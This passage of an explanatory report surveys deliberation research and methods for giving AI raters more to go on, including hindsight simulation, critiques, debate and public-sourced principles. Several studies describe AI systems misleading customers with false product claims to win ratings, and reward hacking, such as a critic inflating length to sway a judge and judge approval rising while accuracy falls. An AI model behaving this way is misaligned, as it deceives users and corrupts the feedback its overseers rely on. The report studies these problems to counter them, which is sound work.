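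The second experiment was much larger. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, interviewed 2,001 adults across Tanzania about what the country should do with its newly discovered natural gas. They randomly chose 702 people to watch a half-hour video on the options and the arguments for and against them. Of these, they invited 401, again at random, to a two-day event in Dar es Salaam with small-group discussions and questions to experts, and 370 came. Some weeks later, interviewers asked everyone the same questions by phone.

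The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.3 would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 62nd.

| Outcome | Video only | Video and event |
|---|---|---|
| Support for exporting the gas | −0.02 | 0.27 |
| Support for saving the revenue | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Support for paying the revenue to citizens in cash | −0.01 | −0.29 |
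| Support for spending on social services over infrastructure | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Support for openness and independent oversight | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Knowledge about the gas | 0.13 | 0.33 |

People learned something from the video, but it had no detectable effect on their opinions. The event clearly changed opinions on exports, cash payments and social spending, and probably on oversight. People began firmly in favour of spending the money rather than saving it, and stayed that way.

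Sandefur and colleagues conclude that deliberation itself, not information, caused the changes, which goes a little further than their design allows. People at the event also heard from experts and learned more than those who only watched the video, so they had more information as well as more discussion. The New Haven sessions also combined the two. To isolate discussion, researchers would need one group that hears the experts and goes home, and another that talks without them. These experiments do show that a short, balanced briefing on its own did little to change opinions.

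A developer who wants people's considered judgments on a contested question should be wary of relying on a briefing alone. A briefing may well be enough when raters lack only a fact they can check, such as the length of a lease.

Another way to save money is to hold the discussion online, which avoids travel. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) describes a deliberative poll on climate and energy in which 962 Americans talked by video in 104 small groups. Software moderated the discussions by managing the queue to speak, limiting each turn to 45 seconds, prompting people who had said nothing and intervening when language was uncivil. Participants' answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. They rated the platform at least as highly as people in other projects had rated human moderators, although that doesn't show that both kinds of moderator lead people to the same conclusions.

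### Why some groups move to extremes

In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie ran an experiment in Colorado with about 60 people from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. They divided the participants into groups of about six, each from a single city. Each group discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions and tried to reach a verdict. When members gave their opinions privately afterwards, those from Boulder had become more liberal and those from Colorado Springs more conservative. Opinions within each group had also become more alike.

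Sunstein calls this pattern the law of *group polarisation*. Discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leans, and he gives two main reasons. When most members favour one side, most of the arguments they hear will support it. People also compare themselves with the rest of the group and shift their positions to match. Six restaurant owners who love their work could talk each other into telling the nurse to sign the lease at once, though each of them alone might have told her to wait.

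If a developer recruited like-minded raters and asked them to agree on the better answer, discussion might make them more confident in their first reaction. The model could then be trained on that reaction.

In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Robert Luskin and colleagues examined 21 deliberative polls for group polarisation and two related problems: *homogenisation*, in which members' opinions become more alike, and *domination*, in which the group moves towards the opinions of its more privileged members. They found no strong or regular pattern of any of the three.

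These results may conflict because the studies were designed differently. Each Colorado group consisted of people from the same side, while deliberative polls mix people at random. Deliberative polls also supply arguments for both sides, use moderators and last for days. The Colorado groups had to seek a verdict, which deliberative polls avoid. Luskin and colleagues observe that making a group decide together may change how discussion affects its members.

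Comparing whole designs can't tell us which difference between them matters most. A Finnish experiment on immigration, published by Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä in 2015, suggests that the mix of people isn't the only one that matters. They grouped like-minded people together but gave them briefing material and moderators, and concluded that these safeguards can limit polarisation. This is encouraging for developers whose raters come from a narrow pool, though finding a varied panel still seems safer.

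In Tanzania, Sandefur and colleagues could test for influence directly because, by chance, random assignment made some groups more favourable to a policy than others at the start. They found no sign that members moved towards their group's initial opinions, or towards those of its men or its richer or better-educated members. But these estimates are imprecise. For cash payments, they are compatible with a member's later opinion rising by half a point for every point by which the rest of the group began more favourable. The estimate for the influence of moderators' own opinions is more precise, and is compatible with very little influence at most.

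The convergence between Democrats and Republicans in Dallas doesn't rule out group polarisation, because two parties can move closer together while the group as a whole moves further in the direction it already leaned. A rough check is to combine the published party averages, weighting them by the number of participants in each party and leaving out independents. On 17 of the 26 proposals, this combined average moved further in the direction it already leaned, and on the other nine it moved the opposite way. If the direction were random, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in six. So there is no clear evidence of group polarisation here, but the results refute it less firmly than the headline figures might suggest.

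### People who only read the conclusions

Very few chatbot users will ever sit on a panel, so it matters whether a panel's conclusions can help people who didn't take part. The longest record on this question comes from Oregon.

In 2009 Oregon set up the Citizens' Initiative Review to help voters evaluate the policy proposals on their ballots. For each review, a group of voters chosen roughly at random spends four or five days questioning supporters, opponents and neutral experts. The group then writes a one-page statement, which the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to voters.

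In *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?*, Ársælsson and Gastil (2025) combined 13 experiments on such statements, run between 2010 and 2018 in Oregon and four other states. Nearly 11,000 voters who had not yet voted took part. Some read the panel's statement, while others read the official voter guide or nothing. All then judged whether factual claims about the proposal were true and said how sure they were. Scores for each answer ranged from −2 (confidently wrong) to +2 (confidently right).

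Reading the statement modestly improved people's scores. Gains were similar across many kinds of voter, though slightly smaller for members of racial and ethnic minorities and for some income groups. Ársælsson and Gastil found that neither faith in deliberation nor prior knowledge explained these differences. An earlier analysis of the same data found that Democrats and Republicans learned similar amounts.

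The experiments tested people on claims that appeared in the statement, so the gains partly measure whether they had absorbed the page they had just read. In a real election, many voters never open the pamphlet. Still, the test is harder than it sounds, because people often reject facts that don't suit their side.

In a more recent experiment in Finland, reading a citizens' jury's statement increased people's knowledge of the issue but didn't change their attitudes. University of Turku's *Citizens’ Jury Statement Increased Readers’ Knowledge of the Issue* describes how Leino, Jäske and Setälä gave some residents of Lapland the jury's statement on forest policy and gave others a news story about the jury. A third group read nothing. The news story concentrated on three controversial recommendations and left out the background. It didn't increase knowledge in general, reinforced some false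 beliefs and made readers more dissatisfied with how the forests were run.

This fits the Tanzanian result, where the video raised knowledge but did not change opinions. It also means that a chatbot's summary of a panel's conclusions won't necessarily persuade users. If a panel decided after a weekend of argument that a parent may risk the family's savings, the nurse's husband could read and understand the summary and still think the risk reckless. If the chatbot reported only the panel's most surprising conclusion, he might end up knowing less than before.

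### Whether the new opinion is better

People can change their minds for the worse. Large shifts of opinion in a deliberative poll show that participants were open to influence, but a charming expert who misled them could have caused the same shifts. Researchers therefore look for other signs that the new opinions are better.

The most common test of whether deliberation improves opinions is whether participants know more afterward. They usually do better on factual questions after a deliberative poll, and Farrar and colleagues report that in earlier polls the people who ended up knowing most also tended to change their opinions most. This counts against the suspicion that discussion only sways people who are confused. But a quiz covers only a few facts, which may not be the ones that matter. For example, a participant could learn where Tanzania found its gas and still not know whether the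 proceeds should be handed out in cash.

A second sign is coherence between people's preferences. Suppose three panel members rank three pieces of advice for the nurse: keep the hospital job, go part-time and run a weekend stall, or open the café.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Keep the job | Weekend stall | Café |
| Ben | Weekend stall | Café | Keep the job |
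| Carla | Café | Keep the job | Weekend stall |

The panel prefers keeping the job to the stall, the stall to the café, and the café to keeping the job, each by two votes to one. These majority preferences form a cycle, so the winner depends on which two options the panel votes on. A reward model trained on these choices could not represent the cycle, because it gives each answer a single score. The best it could do is score all three the same.

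The circle disappears if the options lie on a line, here from cautious to bold, and each member likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Such preferences are called *single-peaked*. Anna's and Ben's fit this pattern, but Carla likes both ends better than the middle. If discussion led her to rank the stall second, the stall would beat both alternatives.

Farrar and colleagues measure how close a group comes to this ideal as S = m/n, where n is the number of people and m is the number in the largest subset whose preferences are single-peaked along a shared line. The panel starts at 2/3 and would reach 1 if Carla changed her ranking. In New Haven, formal discussion made preferences more single-peaked, especially on tax sharing. That makes a majority's verdict more meaningful and easier to train on, though the verdict may still be wrong. Farrar and colleagues acknowledge that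 people may have just adopted the ordering that politicians conventionally use.

Researchers also check whether people act on their opinions. In the follow-up to America in One Room, participants' policy views were more closely related to their votes than the control group's were. The relationship was strongest for the views participants held in July 2020, after much of the change from the weekend had faded. The result is therefore better evidence that they had become more consistent voters than that the opinions they formed in Dallas were sound.

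Agreement with experts is an awkward test to apply, though it may seem the most direct one. In Tanzania, discussion moved people towards standard economic advice on exporting gas and overseeing the revenue, but they still wanted to spend the money rather than save it. When Sandefur and colleagues put eight of the questions to 124 members of the country's elite, including academics and government officials, the answers differed significantly from the public's on five, and on three the balance of opinion was reversed. The elite were noticeably less keen on international oversight of the gas revenue, and some of them were officials who would have been subject to it.

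## Giving individual raters more to go on before they judge

Developers cannot hold a weekend of discussion about each of the thousands of answers used to train a reward model. An easier option is to keep one rater per answer and give that rater more to judge by, such as the consequences of the answer or an argument against it. Research on how raters work suggests that just telling them to take their time, though easier still, would not do much.

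### How raters read and decide

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) studied what raters look at by blurring the text of 1,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, so that people had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Each pair went to three of the 300 paid participants, who picked the more helpful answer.

Participants rarely skipped the start of an answer but skipped more as it went on, particularly in the answer they rejected. They reread something in 54% of cases, most often in the answer they chose, perhaps to confirm a decision they had already made. If an answer to the nurse mentions the lease only in its last sentence, a rater may never see the warning.

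Participants picked the same answer as the dataset's original rater 59% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Those who disagreed with each other had read slightly more slowly than those who agreed (338 milliseconds per word against 315) and had gone back and forth between the two answers more often. Hard choices probably slow people down and divide them, so this doesn't mean that slow reading makes judgments worse. But a developer can't treat a long reading time as a sign of a reliable rating.

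Even an hour may not be enough if raters don't know what to look for. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked programmers from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT to review code containing deliberately inserted bugs. The reviewers typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece and could run the code, yet they caught far fewer bugs than AI models did. Some didn't know the software library involved, and they couldn't have learned it by rereading the code.

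### Showing the rater what happened next

The shopping assistant that Liang and colleagues studied in *Machine Bullshit* could win approval with false claims because customers rated it before they had opened their purchases. Some of the same researchers had already tried a remedy, which *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*. The assistant gives its advice, the customer decides what to buy, and a *world model*, an AI model that predicts how events will unfold, simulates the result. The rater judges the advice only after seeing that result. Simulation avoids the long wait for real consequences, and training doesn't require anyone to suffer from bad advice.

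In their main test, a customer chooses among three products, each with a price and eight features. Again, only the assistant can see the table of features, which leaves some unspecified. Each customer has one absolute requirement, and some also want the lowest price. Liang and colleagues score the result with a measure of *utility*:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the required feature
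- otherwise, the lowest price of any product with the feature, divided by the price the customer paid

In one example, a customer needs a television that can play 3D films. Televisions A ($1,807) and B ($1,475) can play them, but the table doesn't show whether C ($953) can. An assistant trained on immediate feedback told the customer that all three could, and the customer bought C. An assistant trained with hindsight admitted that it had no information about C and recommended B.

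Suppose C arrives and can't play 3D films. The table shows invented ratings, out of five, for the two purchases and for a third in which the assistant mentions only A.

| What the assistant does | Purchase | Rating on the spot | Rating after delivery | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely says that C plays 3D films | C, $953 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| Admits it doesn't know about C and recommends B | B, $1,475 | 4 | 5 | 1,475/1,475 = 1 |
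| Mentions only A | A, $1,807 | 4 | 4 | 1,475/1,807 = 0.82 |

A reward model trained on the first set of ratings would score the lie above the honest answer, and one trained on the second would do the reverse.

### Why a simulated outcome removes the incentive to mislead

A rater who judges on the spot has to guess how things will turn out, and the assistant's answer can influence that guess. Liang and colleagues express this with two averages of the customer's utility:

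> foresight value = average utility, if the world is as the customer believes after the conversation
>
> hindsight value = average utility, if the world is as the world model predicts

Suppose the false claim leaves the customer 95% sure that C plays 3D films. Buying C has a utility of 1 if it does play them, because C is the cheapest, and −1 if it doesn't. The foresight value is therefore 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The world model's estimate, which is made without access to the conversation, is only 20%, so the hindsight value is 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60. Praising C doesn't change the hindsight value, so the assistant can raise its score only by getting the customer to buy something better.

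Liang and colleagues note that this works even if the world model makes mistakes, since the assistant can't cause those mistakes by talking. That removes the incentive to raise false hopes, but tuning could still exploit mistakes that the assistant didn't cause. If the world model wrongly predicted that every cheap television plays 3D films, an assistant that always recommended the cheapest one would score well. Likewise, a simulator that overestimated how well cafés do would reward congratulating the nurse.

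A television reveals its faults on the first evening, but many decisions take longer to play out. Liang and colleagues prove that the consequences a rater hasn't yet seen matter exponentially less as the rater sees further ahead. In a simplified form, their limit on the error is

> γⁿ × d / (1 − γ)

Here n is the number of periods the rater has seen, d is the largest difference one period can make, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later periods less weight. If each period is a month, γ is 0.9 and d is 1, the unseen consequences of opening the café could be worth up to 10 points on the first day, 2.8 after a year and 0.8 after two years. The result assumes the rater sees what really happens, so it can't be used to estimate how far ahead a simulation can look before its predictions become worthless.

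### What happened in training

A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, did all the rating during training in place of people. It played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose which of two shops had given the better service. It supplied 10,000 comparisons for each of three kinds of assistant, which advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the main hindsight condition, the model was told whether the product it had bought met the requirement, and then chose between the shops.

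The shopping assistant's satisfaction ratings rose during training with both kinds of feedback, but customers' utility fell with immediate feedback and rose with hindsight. For one small model, average utility ended at −0.71 after immediate feedback and +0.18 after hindsight. A score of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed. The hindsight score is much better, but not far above the zero a customer would get by buying nothing. When the small model simulated the outcomes itself, which it did less accurately, utility still reached +0.12.

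Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of another small model, one trained each way, on 200 people. Each person consulted one version and rated it before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. They could then keep or return the product, which gave a measure of regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
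| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two versions about equally before they knew the outcome, so a developer could not have told from immediate ratings that one version was misleading customers. This is good evidence that hindsight can improve advice, at least where people have a simple requirement and can soon find out whether it was met.

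Training with hindsight made the model more truthful about products, but the evidence that it would make a model less sycophantic is weaker. On a separate test of how far answers shift with the user's stated preferences, where lower is better, the untuned model scored 0.685. Training with hindsight lowered this only slightly, to 0.667, and training on immediate feedback raised it to 0.700.

### What a simulation can miss

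In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which a $950 machine and a $770 machine both had. An assistant trained with hindsight said only the $950 machine met the requirement. The customer bought it, found that the racks did adjust, and had no reason to complain. The purchase scored 770/950, or 0.81, on the utility measure.

People usually see only the results of the option they chose. The nurse will find out how the café does, but not what would have happened if she had taken unpaid leave instead. A simulation can show both outcomes, and Liang and colleagues also trained a version in which the customer learns about all the products. But this makes the rating depend even more on the simulator, and looking up a dishwasher's racks in a table is much easier than predicting a café's winter takings or how well the nurse would get on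 with her sister after six months of debt.

The simulated people may be wrong too, and matching real people is harder when their preferences are less obvious. Liang and colleagues' stand-in chose the same shop as the majority of real participants in all ten shopping scenarios they tested. In tests of simulated users for coding assistants, *TellOnce* (2026) reports that the simulation identified the preference behind a real researcher's correction about 67% of the time. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) reports that AI models playing students with a particular misconception tended to drop it after almost any feedback, even feedback about some other misconception. A simulated nurse might similarly give up her misreading of the lease after a vague hint, and the assistant would learn that a vague hint is enough.

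### Showing the rater a critique

Raters can be shown critiques that point out flaws in an answer, which doesn't require predicting the future. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries of long texts. Those who saw eight critiques written by an AI model found about 50% more flaws. When the writer of a summary had deliberately hidden a flaw, people found it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without them. People with critiques took little extra time and rated AI-written summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. A reward model trained on their ratings would have learned a stricter standard.

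Two years later, McAleese and colleagues trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code. It also found errors in hundreds of answers, most of them not about code, that raters had marked as flawless in ChatGPT's training data. But it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with it wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did by itself.

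Raters may also stop thinking for themselves. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters given a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) by asking people to check factual claims in AI answers. They focused on 280 sentences that an AI fact-checker was unsure about, and split the participants into ten groups that saw different parts of the fact-checker's work.

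Without help, people judged 69.3% of these sentences correctly. Those who saw only search results and quotations from relevant web pages judged 73.3% correctly, the only significant improvement. Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict judged up to 86% correctly when the verdict was right, but did worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Seeing only the evidence helped raters when the fact-checker was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. So a developer who wants raters to notice the five-year lease might do better to show them the clause than an AI's opinion of it.

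By a third round of experiments, the evidence no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and the fullest version of the fact-checker's report made raters less accurate. The raters had had more practice by then, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Help that works for new raters may need to be replaced as they gain experience.

Raters' attitudes toward AI also matter. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked an AI's labels on tables of emissions data, and those who liked AI more corrected fewer of its mistakes. A developer who recruits raters from a chatbot's most enthusiastic users may get the people least likely to question its answers.

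### Letting two models argue

In a *debate*, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a rater decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. In early experiments, short debates did not help people answer questions about a story, but later debates did when the debaters could quote from a text that the rater couldn't see.

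Two newer studies tested debate on people who already had opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked judges, half with mainstream views and half sceptical, to assess claims about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Both studies compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the true answer in some sessions and the false one in others.

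| Study | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The single adviser did the most damage to people who started with the right answer. When Rahman and colleagues gave these people an adviser who argued for the wrong answer, only 49% still answered correctly afterwards. A rater who reads only one confident answer is in a similar position.

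Debate helped mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points each. It was clearly better than the single adviser only for the mainstream group, because sceptics also improved somewhat with the adviser.

The gain in the study by Carro and colleagues looks larger than it is because their judges began below 50% and would have improved even by guessing at random. After the debate, 53 of the 92 judges answered correctly, and random guessing would do at least as well about 9% of the time. The debate corrected some false beliefs but left these judges not much better than chance. Letting them discuss the question among themselves afterwards brought no further improvement.

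One of the ten groups in the fact-checking experiment also saw a short debate, with a full case for each verdict, and did no better than people without help. Jain and colleagues suspect that raters may have ignored the debate. The result is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that people accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw merits and demerits together. The debates about COVID-19 ran for three rounds and let judges question both sides, which may partly explain why they worked better.

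A long exchange isn't always necessary, at least for AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a strong model and a weaker judge on code and logic puzzles. A critic helped in three of them, where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. A single independent critique gave almost all the benefit.

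These experiments measured judgments without training a model on them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using mathematics problems and a weaker AI model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, its approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. They then had the trained model also act as a critic, which earned reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. With the critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher (74.7% against 72.6%) and stayed near its peak.

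In preliminary runs, however, the critic learned to write longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of 150 words stopped this, but it also left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Nobody knows whether human raters would resist a critic trained to win against them. For example, a critic rewarded for turning raters against the congratulations might learn to tell them stories about bankruptcy.

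### Questions with no outcome to reveal

All these experiments used questions with right answers. The café's success or failure can't settle whether a parent may risk the family's savings, because even if it thrives, a cautious parent can still say that the nurse was lucky. Waiting for the real result gives raters only one outcome, but a developer can run a simulation many times and show them how often families in her position lose everything, so that one stroke of luck doesn't decide the rating. The raters would still have to decide how much risk is too much.

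AI tools also seem to help less on matters of opinion. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a set of reward models, compared annotators' choices with a trusted set of human labels. On objective questions, annotators with AI tools matched the labels 87% of the time, compared with 81% for those without. On subjective questions, the figures were 77% and 76%. The trusted label on a subjective question is also somebody's opinion, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake.

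In a debate about the family's savings, the rater might side with the better speaker even if both models are honest. A developer could check for this by having the models swap sides and repeat the debate with new raters. If the same model keeps winning whichever side it takes, the ratings mostly measure its skill at arguing. If neither model has an advantage and the raters remain divided, they may have understood both cases and still disagree about what a parent owes a child.

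## From a panel's conclusions to a model's behaviour

Suppose a developer asks 500 citizens, chosen by lot, to discuss how a chatbot should behave. If each spends 12 hours on it, the panel might get through 20 proposals in 6,000 person-hours. Raters who take two minutes to choose between two answers could make 180,000 comparisons in the same time. The panel's conclusions may well be wiser, but they won't cover most of the requests a chatbot receives, such as one from a nurse who has misread her lease, so the developer has to generalize from them.

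The table gives three routes from a panel to a trained model.

| Route | What the panel supplies | Conversion | Training | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written principles | Rules for how a chatbot should behave | Developers reword the rules as instructions to an AI judge | The judge chooses between answers, and its choices train the model | People's reasons, and how they would weigh one rule against another |
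| Members' own comparisons | Choices between pairs of answers | Developers may give some members' choices more weight | The model learns from the choices, as in ordinary RLHF | People's reasons, and their views on topics they never compared |
| Opinion shares | Private answers to survey questions | Developers work out what share of the panel gave each answer | Developers adjust the model until its answers match those shares | People's reasons, and which views tend to go together |

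None of these routes requires deliberation, because people can write rules, compare answers or fill in a survey based on their first reactions. Several of the projects below relied largely on first reactions.

### What people concluded about chatbots

A deliberative poll that Meta held in October 2023 illustrates what a panel can supply. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the opinions of 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who discussed chatbots by video over a weekend. Another 1,108 people formed the control group. For five of the proposals, the table shows the share of participants in favour before and after the discussions.

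| Chatbots should… | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | 42% → 30% | 34% → 25% | 45% → 38% | 44% → 34% |
| Use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | 77% → 83% | 78% → 81% | 75% → 88% | 67% → 78% |
| Be as humanlike as possible, if the user knows | 53% → 63% | 53% → 58% | 46% → 62% | 47% → 52% |
| Use data such as online activity to personalise answers | 70% → 65% | 33% → 32% | 57% → 59% | 47% → 43% |
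| Be predictable and inoffensive by default | 66% → 73% | 61% → 66% | 68% → 66% | 63% → 67% |

Participants also rated each proposal from 0 to 10, which allows a comparison with the control group. Ratings of the first two proposals shifted significantly in every country except Germany. Ratings of the third shifted significantly only in Spain, and ratings of the last two did not shift significantly in any country.

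Across 36 proposals and four countries, 30 of the 144 comparisons were significant, when chance alone would produce about seven. Opinions did change, but less than one might expect. If people change their minds mostly on unfamiliar questions, as the New Haven researchers suggested, they should have changed them often about chatbots in 2023.

Where deliberation didn't change opinions, a developer could have used the ones people held beforehand and saved the cost of the weekend. Chang and colleagues rightly count these unchanged opinions as considered judgments too, since people kept them after hearing the arguments against them. Deliberation also did little to narrow the differences between countries on personalisation. Support for using people's online activity was 37 points higher in Brazil than in Germany before deliberation and 33 points higher afterwards.

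Some people who appeared to change their minds were forming an opinion for the first time. In Germany, the share who wanted informational chatbots to put predictable answers before edgy ones rose from 63% to 75%, while the share who answered "don't know" fell by almost the same amount, from 14% to 3%. If an interface had made those undecided people choose at the start, a reward model would have been trained on choices based on little thought.

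The comparison with the control group has weaknesses. Only 39% of the people invited to the discussions took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey, so the two groups may differ in patience or interest. In Germany, the groups' views already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the discussions. The largest German shift, towards using sources from the user's own national organisations, was about one point on the scale, and roughly half of it came from the control group moving the other way.

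Broxmeyer (2024) explains in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that Meta published the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them. Chang and colleagues describe what people thought, but they do not describe a model trained on those opinions.

Organisers have since held several more deliberative polls on AI. Meta's next forum, in October 2024, was about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI*). A year later, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that help make decisions in areas such as jobs and housing (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). In November 2025, Meta held a forum on AI wearables (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

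That same month, six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part in a forum where 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier tasks if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. They also preferred an agent that asks users about their cultural norms to one that guesses. Conclusions like these would be fairly easy to write down as rules. The organisers have announced another forum for 2026.

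### Principles for an AI judge

Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, uses written principles in place of some human ratings. A model writes pairs of answers, an AI judge picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle, and developers use the judge's choices as training data. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tried this method with principles from the public.

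The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and demands that this kind of training can't meet, which left 275 statements.

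To choose among these, they used the two groups into which Polis had sorted participants by their voting patterns:

> group-aware consensus = (share of group 1 who agree) × (share of group 2 who agree)

A statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. This rule protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but it also removes the questions on which people disagree. If 90% of one group and 40% of the other wanted chatbots to discourage parents from risking the family's savings, the statement would score 0.36. The constitution would then give the nurse's chatbot no guidance on that question, even though the votes contained much information about it.

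The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, producing 75 principles. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They trained one model on this Public constitution and another on a Standard constitution that Anthropic had written, keeping everything else the same.

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and raters found them about equally helpful. The Public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Raters slightly preferred the Standard model on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

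The Public model's answers to political survey questions also matched Americans' opinions slightly less well, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined more often to give an opinion. If so, it was doing what people had asked, since they wanted it to be impartial. People's rules for a chatbot are a different target from their own opinions, and a model that follows the rules more closely can match the opinions less well.

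This is good evidence that public principles can change a model without making it less capable, but it isn't evidence about considered judgment. Participants' votes were closer to immediate approval of rules, because they read and voted on statements without talking to each other. Huang and colleagues suggest that letting participants deliberate could give "a more reflective public voice".

Participants also didn't rank the principles, so the AI had to decide which to follow when two conflicted. Under one principle, the judge should choose the friendliest response, and under another, the most unbiased and objective one. For the nurse who thinks she can leave the lease after a year, the friendliest response might congratulate her, while the most objective one might correct her.

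### From rankings of answers to written rules

OpenAI derived rules from people's reactions to answers. In its *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 requests where the ideal answer is a matter of opinion. For each request, they ranked four answers, explained their ranking, scored the answers against checklists and wrote criteria of their own.

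OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers by following the company's Model Spec. The model's rankings matched participants' about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches participants' preferences, because OpenAI had previously trained the model on data about human preferences, and some of the agreement could come from that training.

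OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, an AI model proposed a change to the Model Spec, and OpenAI kept the change if it brought the ranker's choices closer to participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. However, a researcher couldn't read all the explanations if a million people took part.

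OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, put off others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. Because OpenAI uses the Model Spec as a framework for training and evaluation, an adopted rule could affect how its models behave. But the company didn't ask participants whether the new rules expressed what they had meant. It also acknowledged that participants had judged answers in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and that they needed more context and more time to deliberate.

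### Letting the public set aims and experts write rules

People can agree about what they want and still disagree about how to get it. A voter who wants the nurse's family to be secure may prefer the congratulations because she thinks cafés are safe businesses. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) tries to separate goals from methods by asking the public for objectives and leaving the rules to experts.

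The researchers tested the idea on requests about mental health. Around 300 members of the US public contributed statements online, GPT-4 condensed those with broad support into draft objectives, and seven mental-health experts revised them in a two-hour workshop. Another 300 or so members of the public then voted. Support for the final sets of objectives was between 96% and 98%, and at least 92% in every demographic and political group they examined.

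That near-unanimity is partly a product of the method, which kept only objectives with more than 75% support overall. Broad aims are also easy to agree on. Nearly everyone would want children to be safe and parents to be free to pursue work they love, but in the nurse's case these aims conflict. Under this method, experts weigh such aims against each other in the rules.

The experts produced between 9 and 27 rules for each of three kinds of request, and judged how far each rule would help achieve the objectives. An AI grader then scores an answer on how well it follows each rule, from −1 to 1:

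> score = sum of (how well the answer follows the rule × the rule's weight) / sum of weights

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "point out missing facts" has a weight of 0.6 and "acknowledge the person's hopes" a weight of 0.3. A blunt warning about the lease might score 1 on the first rule and −0.5 on the second. Its overall score would be (0.6 − 0.15) / 0.9, or 0.5. A developer could use such scores instead of a reward model's.

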